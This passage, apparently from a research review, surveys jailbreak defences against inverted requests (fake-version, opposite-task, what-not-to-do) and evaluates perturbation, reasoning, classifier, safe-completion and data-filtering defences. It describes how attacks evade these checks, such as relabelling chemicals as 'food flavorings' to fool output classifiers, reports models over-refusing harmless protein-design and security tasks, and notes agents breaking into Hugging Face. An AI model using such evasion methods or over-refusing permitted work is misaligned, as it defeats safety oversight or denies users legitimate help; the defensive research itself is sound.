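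The result may not carry over to other attacks that rely on a model's understanding. SmoothLLM raised the success rate of Puzzler, which gives clues based on precautions, from 36% to 46% on one benchmark with Gemma-2-9B and hardly changed it on the others. In Yucheng Li and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM also lowered GPT-4's average score on the exam questions from 69.7 to 58.0, and GPT-4 refused 4.1% of them.

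### Reminders and the instruction to be truthful

Other defences leave the request as it is and add text around it. They make sense if the model would have refused had it given safety more weight. A developer can put safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. A self-reminder puts an instruction to answer responsibly before and after the user's request. A third method shows the model examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes a version with two examples, both from AdvBench.

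These three defences reduced POATE's success rate by 40% to 49%, so lack of attention to safety may explain part of the attack's success. The effect varied widely between models. Examples of refusals cut the average success rate from 58% to 11% on Phi-3-mini, but only from 73% to 51% on GPT-4o. If the refused requests are direct, as AdvBench's are, the examples have the same gap as the safety training they are meant to reinforce.

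SafeDecoding makes unsafe continuations less likely as the model chooses each word. This requires extra training and access to the probabilities behind each word, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. SafeDecoding reduced POATE's success rate by about 58% on the four open models, more than any of the reminders did, but more than one request in five still succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence aimed specifically at fake-version requests. They added an instruction not to lie or make untrue statements, and averaged the results over eight wordings of it.

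| Model | Requests answered, without → with the instruction | Attack success rate, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% → 12.5% | 88.1% → 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% → 42.5% | 90.0% → 25% |

A fake-version request openly asks for what this instruction forbids, so it meets the defence's assumption exactly. But the instruction doesn't make the subject of the request look more harmful. A model that followed the instruction but still answered would give the real procedure. More than half of the answers Vicuna still gave received the top harm rating.

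A model can also comply with the other two forms of inverted request while staying truthful, since a list of mistakes to avoid or a comparison between a cake that rises and one that sinks can be entirely true. The instruction could make models refuse harmless requests for wrong answers, as Llama 3 did, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often.

### Making the model reason before it answers

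Sachdeva and colleagues' own defences are sets of instructions that tell a model to think through a request first. Intent-Aware reasoning concentrates on what the person wants. Suppose a bakery's assistant must not help anyone ruin a cake, and a customer asks how to keep a cake from sinking and how that compares with making one sink. The model:

1. splits the request into the advice and the comparison, and checks whether either has a harmful aim that contrasts with the harmless one;
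2. considers whether answering could cause harm directly or indirectly;
3. answers if the aim is constructive, but otherwise refuses and leaves out any opposing content, including explanations or warnings that could guide someone;
4. checks its decision again and refuses if it is unsure.

Reverse Thinking starts from the answer and works backwards. The model:

1. splits up the request and identifies its constructive and harmful aims;
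2. imagines how someone could misuse the answer;
3. classes the request as unsafe if the answer could enable harm, even in an unusual case;
4. refuses if there is any such risk, however the person worded the request;
5. checks once more that nobody could exploit its reply.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a related approach in which developers train a model to summarise its intended answer and check the summary against safety policies.

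Intent-Aware reasoning reduced POATE's success rate by about 93%, and Reverse Thinking reduced it by about 95%. POATE succeeded in 30 of 750 attempts against Intent-Aware reasoning and 23 of 750 against Reverse Thinking, a difference too small to show that either defence is better. Both stopped every attack on Gemma-2-9B. Intent-Aware reasoning also stopped every attack on GPT-4o but was weakest on Phi-3-mini, where 13% of attacks still succeeded.

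The two defences also reduced the fake-version attack's success rate on Gemma-2-9B from 23% to zero. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The only other model in that test was Llama-3.1-8B, on which the attack had never worked. The team did not test the defences against this attack on GPT-4o, where it succeeded 73% of the time.

Puzzler was harder to stop. On Gemma-2-9B, its average success rate was 21% without a defence, 20% with Intent-Aware reasoning and 11% with Reverse Thinking. Puzzler leaves the attacker's aim unstated, which may be why asking the model to identify the aim hardly helped. Reverse Thinking asks the model to consider possible misuse, which depends less on working out what the person wants.

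The 93% and 95% figures probably overstate how well these defences would work in general. The Intent-Aware instructions refer to a harmful aim that contrasts with a safe one and forbid opposing content, which nearly describes POATE. Sachdeva and colleagues wrote the instructions knowing the attack, but did not then revise the attack to get past them.

They also did not test whether the defences made models refuse harmless requests. The only drawback they measured was delay, which was less than a second per request. Read literally, the instructions would block a great deal, because almost any useful safety advice could help someone cause harm in an unusual case.

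In the paper's own example, a user asked how to debunk election misinformation and requested a contrast. Under Intent-Aware reasoning, Gemma-2-9B refused the whole request and offered general principles for combating misinformation. The contrast was the harmful part, but the user also lost the detailed advice on debunking.

Tests of an older defence called Intention Analysis suggest the possible drawbacks. It has the model state the essential aim of a request and then answer, in either one step or two. GPT-4 refused none of Yucheng Li and colleagues' exam questions with the defence and scored slightly higher than without it. On everyday requests to Llama-2-7B, however, Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the quality of answers from 4.06 to 2.41 out of 5 and more than doubled the time needed to generate them. A stronger model may be better at recognising harmless aims. Exam questions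 are also very different from harmful requests, so a model that answers them all might still refuse a question about avoiding scams.

A better test would use harmless requests that look harmful. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes another defence, includes 775 such prompts, generated with the method of OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, alongside 805 everyday instructions. A test for inverted requests would also need questions about common mistakes, flawed proofs and safety precautions.

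### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published the most direct test of whether such defences suit attacks in ordinary language. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each of six defences assumes about an attack and predicted what would happen if that assumption were false. They tested 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the jailbreaks used role play, invented scenarios or similar methods.

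Without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave harmful answers to 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 to 56, so the average across all six was 13.3%. The table shows the five defences the team tested on single requests.

| Defence | What it needs the attack to be like | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| Perplexity filter | Statistically odd text | 11.5% |
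| SmoothLLM | Easily broken by typos | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | A harmful request with extra text at the end | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Lost when a model fills in missing words | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Lost in paraphrase | 16.0% |

The perplexity filter's detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Erase-and-Check deletes more and more words from the end of a request and passes what remains to a safety filter. Deleting 10% of the text gave the same result as deleting 50%. Pratap and colleagues conclude that fluent attacks have no separate part to remove, because the harmful aim is in the meaning of the whole request.

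Erase-and-Check would also have trouble with an opposite-task request that puts the contrast last. Deleting the end of the baking question leaves an innocent question about how to keep a cake from sinking. Erasing words could help with a fake-version request, since removing the word "fake" would expose the direct request, but a method that deletes only from the end might never reach that word.

Pratap and colleagues also report that defences can make a model less safe. With SmoothLLM, attacks on Phi-4 succeeded 38% of the time, up from 24% without it. They suggest that the typos disturbed the surface features that a weakly trained model bases its refusals on. This is possible, but the rise may be due to chance. It has a *p*-value of about 0.03, and it was the largest in 30 comparisons between a model with a defence and the same model without one. Chance alone would produce about one result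 that extreme in 30 comparisons.

Most of the small differences in the audit's table mean little, because the results can vary by chance. Gemma 4, for example, refused every request without a defence but gave harmful answers 5% of the time with the perplexity filter. The filter can only block requests, so it can't have caused the rise. One larger change, a fall from 56% to 28% on Granite with Self-Denoised Smoothing, is unlikely to be due to chance.

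The broader finding is better supported: none of the five defences reliably protected the two vulnerable models, and the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. A sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, failed to flag 87.9% of the successful multi-message attacks.

The audit does not explain why SmoothLLM did so well against POATE. Its named attack types did not include inverted requests, and it used different models. It also did not systematically measure refusals of harmless requests, and its attackers did not adapt to the defences.

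### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops known attacks may not stop an attacker who knows about the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks tailored to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

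The tests of added instructions are the most relevant here. One defence, RPO, uses an automated search to find text that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Two kinds of tailored attack beat it 96% and 98% of the time. Two other defences protect assistants from hidden commands in documents or web pages by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but tailored attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences.

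*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) makes a similar point about defences that read a model's internal state. It cites an attack that succeeded every time against both released models of one such defence. The attack differed in only three ways from the one the defence's developers had used to test it.

These are worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A casual user who asks for a list of mistakes to avoid is a much weaker attacker, and a defence that fails against Nasr and colleagues' attacks may still stop many such users.

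Nobody seems to have run a test like this on Intent-Aware reasoning or Reverse Thinking. Both add instructions to a request, much as RPO adds text, but they also make the model reason, which could make them stronger. But the model has to read the attacker's words to reason about them. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) reports that Intention Analysis, which has the same weakness, did poorly against complex jailbreaks that impose a role on the model or tell it to disregard its instructions. Without such a test, POATE's low success rates against the two defences show only that they stop the version of the attack they were designed for.

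### Restating the request before checking it

If inverted requests succeed because of their wording, a developer could rewrite each one as a direct request and check whether the model refuses that. There seems to be no published test of this on inverted requests, but two teams have tested something similar on other jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues' SAID has the target model reduce a request to one or more short aims, leaving out stories, examples and indirect phrasing. It then puts a brief opening such as "Can I" before each aim and rejects the original request if the model refuses any of them. Against six attacks on Vicuna-7B, SAID lowered the average harm score from 4.34 to 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the quality of answers to everyday requests fell only from 3.84 to 3.76. The models tested were old, and none of the six attacks used inversion.

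Yucheng Li and colleagues' SecurityLingua uses a small separate model to select which words of a request to keep. It then presents the shortened version to the target model as what the user wants. Across four attacks and three models, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 35% to 1%, and GPT-4 refused no exam questions.

Both methods remove padding, and an inverted request may not have any. In a request for a fake bread recipe, "fake" is part of what the person claims to want. A faithful summary would keep the word, so the model would receive much the same request. A summary without the word would expose the recipe request, but it would also misrepresent the request of a novelist who really wants a fake. SecurityLingua can only delete words, so a question about how to stop a cake from sinking could become one about how to sink it.

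Opposite-task requests are the most promising case for SAID. If the summary lists the harmful contrast as a separate aim, the model would receive something close to a direct request, which models nearly always refuse. SAID would then also reject the protective half, unless developers changed the method to answer that half.

Guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model, have a similar limitation. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that Meta's LlamaGuard caught 81.6% of unsafe requests without jailbreaks, but only 57.5% with them. A guard built to handle disguised text caught 94.1% of the jailbreaks, with substantial gains on requests that hid their wording. This approach may not help with inverted requests in plain English, because they have no hidden wording to recover.

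Developers may also leave inverted requests out of their tests by accident. *DARWIN* (2026), which develops an attacker and a guard model together, uses a judge to check whether a disguised request keeps its original aim. Under the judge's instructions, a request loses that aim if it replaces harmful help with prevention. This rule is sensible for purely protective questions, but the judge might also reject a protective question that asks for a contrast. If so, the tests could miss some opposite-task attacks.

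Even a perfect restatement of a what-not-to-do request in positive form would leave out the reason for asking. A request for piracy sites becomes "name some piracy sites" whether the person wants to block them or use them.

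## Defences that judge or change the answer, and the cost to legitimate questions

Developers can avoid some of these problems by checking the answer instead of the request. If a bakery's AI assistant writes out the secret bread recipe, it reveals the secret whether the customer asked for the real recipe, a fake one or a list of mistakes to avoid. A check that recognises the recipe could block the answer in each case, and also when the request uses a wording nobody has tried yet.

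This works less well when a protective answer contains the harmful information, as a useful warning about a scam does. A check that blocks anything a scammer could use will also block the warning, but one that allows warnings will let through harmful material written as a warning.

A check can also fail when an answer says that what follows is fake and then gives the true procedure. If the check gives weight to that claim, it may pass the answer, because testing the claim takes expert knowledge. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) falsified details in 24 dangerous answers that had scored highly on FORTRESS, a benchmark that marks answers against checklists, and none of them lost any marks. Treating a convincing fake as real is therefore safer, although this blocks some harmless fiction.

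### Safe-completion training

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, checks answers during training and rewards them for being both safe and helpful. Refusal training instead teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the engineering version, but it referred the user to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

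The first stage of training uses examples of three kinds of answer: full answers to harmless requests, general guidance where details would be dangerous, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives. In the second stage, the reward is safety multiplied by helpfulness. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a safe alternative, so a useful refusal can earn a good reward.

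OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old version required the model to refuse if a user seemed to want advice on committing a crime. The new one classes an answer as unsafe if it would make the crime materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' best-known methods in general terms but may not give instructions. The model must still refuse anyone who states a harmful purpose, but this rule won't stop inverted requests, because they state a harmless one.

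Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and kept everything else the same to isolate the effect of the training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. An automated grader scored the models' answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

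| Human ratings | Trained to refuse | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

According to the automated grader, safe completions made the controlled model safer on "dual-use" requests, which have harmless and harmful uses. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

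GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the version with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a 1-to-4 scale.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model can raise its score just by adding safety advice to its refusals.

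Yuan and colleagues report no test on inverted requests. For an opposite-task request, their reward should favour an answer that gives the protective advice, which counts as helpful, and omits the harmful contrast, which would lower the safety score. For a fake-version request, training would reward leaking harmful content if the scoring model rated that content as safe because it was labelled "fake".

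A later independent test suggests that keeping an answer general doesn't make it safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and sent them to 20 models. The models rarely refused the dual-use versions outright. When they answered in general terms, a judge model rated 58% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. When they gave concrete help with a safer version of the task instead, the judge rated only 19% unsafe.

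The models chose which kind of answer to give, so they may have given only general answers to the riskiest requests. But the result makes sense if an explanation of how something fails can help an attacker even when it contains no instructions. Models were also less consistently safe on requests for explanations and troubleshooting than on requests for plans and procedures. What-not-to-do requests usually ask for explanations or troubleshooting.

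Uppaal and colleagues worded each dual-use request in five ways, and in a quarter of cases a model answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. When the team separately asked GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, about requests it had answered unsafely, it often correctly classified them as calling for a limited answer.

### Classifiers that monitor answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate system block harmful answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the request and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content.

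Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past a classifier that saw only the answer. Some told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. The team therefore switched to classifiers that read the request and the answer together. The final version works as follows:

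1. A probe monitors the protected model's internal state during every exchange.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores and cuts the answer off if the result is too high.

Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

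| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Share of user traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

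The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, down from 0.38% for the first published version. No attack on the final system obtained answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

The gain in robustness over the old system is less certain than the fall in cost. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the main test also broke the two-classifier system on all eight questions, using automated tools and considerable effort.

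Cunningham and colleagues report no results for inverted requests, although the testers could word their attacks as they liked and may have tried some. The system might handle opposite-task requests well, since it can stop an answer partway through. A user might then get the protective advice and lose only the contrasting part.

Answers to fake-version requests could be harder to classify, because if the classifier's input includes the request, it also includes the word "fake". Researchers could test this by running the classifier on the same true recipe twice, once after a request for the real recipe and once after a request for a fake. If the harm score were lower after the request for a fake, the label would be misleading the classifier.

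### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, however someone words the request. Russinovich cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which applied this method to models that anyone can download. Filtering can't protect models that already exist, and people have sometimes recovered knowledge that developers tried to erase from finished models.

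Filtering the training data should work well against fake-version requests, because a model that never learned the recipe could only invent one. But warnings draw on the same knowledge, so thorough filtering could make the model worse at giving them. Filtering also wouldn't cover information that the model looks up online or receives from the user, such as a program to repair.

### Training a model to give false answers

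Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal values are public, can edit those values to remove its refusals. Russinovich, a researcher at Microsoft, trained eight models to answer dangerous questions fluently but wrongly after such an edit. For each model, Russinovich:

1. removed the refusals from the original and collected its answers to dangerous requests;
2. had the same model rewrite each answer with one critical detail wrong, repeating this until the answer passed automated checks;
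3. trained the model to give the false answers when a simulated attack had removed its refusals, and to behave as before otherwise;
4. sampled new answers under attack and trained the model to prefer those with a fatal flaw to usable ones.

A fatal flaw is an error that makes the procedure fail, like the boiling water in the false bread recipe. The defence met its targets on seven of the eight models. On those seven, an automated judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of answers to new dangerous requests, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. Adjusting for a human expert's verdicts would roughly halve these gains.

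An attacker could sometimes recover the truth by taking the most common value for each detail across 64 answers. This gave a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests tested on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. False answers can also be dangerous. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers that undefended models gave by accident.

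The defence does nothing against inverted requests, because it leaves the released model's normal behaviour unchanged. When Russinovich tried ordinary jailbreaks on the defended Qwen3-14B, the model refused only 1.7% of them. Its answers had fatal flaws 18.6% of the time, about as often as the undefended model's (20.0%).

However, these results are strong evidence against the claim that models cannot fabricate. The models wrote their own false answers in step 2, before any training in deception. That task was much easier than inventing a falsehood in reply to a jailbreak, because the models were given the true answer, precise instructions and repeated attempts. But after training they could do it in one attempt, on requests they had not seen. Their scores on tests of the underlying knowledge hardly changed, so they had not lost the knowledge. Developers can therefore train a model to overcome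 the failure to lie that Zhou and colleagues described.

The results also weaken the argument that a convincing fake has to be mostly true. Under attack, Qwen3-14B's answers gave the correct value for about 52% of critical details without the defence and 16% with it. Yet on dangerous requests from StrongREJECT, the benchmark's own judge scored the defended answers 0.74 on average, close to the 0.79 for undefended ones. The 16% may be somewhat too low, because the marking could count a valid alternative method as wrong. An expert reader would also be harder to fool than a judge that doesn't check facts.

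### How often models refuse harmless questions

People ask which cleaning products not to mix, which mushrooms to avoid and how a common fraud works because they want to stay safe. Many defences make it harder to get answers to such questions. Llama 3's refusal to write anything false also blocked harmless exercises, and the classifier that Anthropic added after the Fable 5 dispute interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

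XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, was the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used it in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open models, most of them a few years old. Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%. On OR-Bench, a much larger benchmark, Llama refused 11.1% and Qwen refused 0.8%.

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones, so over-refusal isn't simply a consequence of making a model safer. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones.

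Specialist questions cause far more refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 harmless protein-design tasks and on matched versions involving dangerous organisms or toxins.

| Model | Refusals of harmless tasks | Refusals of dual-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
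| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks as Opus 4.6, with no gain on dual-use tasks, because both models refused all of those. The tests used the companies' public services, so some refusals may have come from separate filters rather than the models.

These figures seem to conflict with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report. The two results come from different models, but even a single system could produce both. Very few users ask about protein design, so a high refusal rate for people in a sensitive field like this one may barely raise the average over all traffic.

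The best evidence on protective requests comes from computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or vaguely answered 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system more secure and zero for those about reading activity logs.

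The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, but 13.7% when the team removed that statement and kept the tasks the same. The models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks.

The problem persists in newer models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on security tasks that experts had helped sort into safe and risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky task, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, which included finding and explaining a flaw. The three open-weight models rarely refused either kind. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face switched to open-weight models for its defence because the leading models refused to help.

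There seems to be no published measurement of how often models refuse questions with a literal negation, such as which cleaning products not to mix. Researchers could collect such questions from poison-control and fraud-prevention services and check whether models refuse them more often than the same questions without the "not".

### Small error rates when attacks are rare

Even a low false-refusal rate affects many people if nearly all users are innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million questions a day about household chemicals and 100 of them are attacks. A filter that stops 95% of the attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless questions would stop 95 attacks a day and refuse 9,999 harmless questions, about 105 for every attack stopped.

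If *r* is the share of questions that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks the filter stops and *f* the share of harmless questions it refuses, then the share of refusals that are attacks is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

| False-refusal rate | Harmless questions refused | Attacks stopped | Share of refusals that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
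| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

Making the filter stricter isn't always worthwhile. If the filter had to refuse 2% of harmless questions to stop all 100 attacks, it would stop five more attacks but refuse another 9,999 harmless questions.

Attackers can also keep trying, while an innocent user who doesn't know how to reword a question may give up after the first refusal.

How many harmless questions a defence can reasonably refuse depends on the harm it prevents. Refusing 105 of them is reasonable if it prevents a biological weapon, but excessive if it only withholds a warning printed on bleach bottles. That is a good reason to limit the strictest filters to a few very dangerous subjects, as Cunningham and colleagues do. On other subjects, each mistake does less harm if the model gives a partial answer instead of refusing. Someone who asks which cleaning products not to mix can still get the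 list and some first-aid advice, even if the model leaves out quantities.
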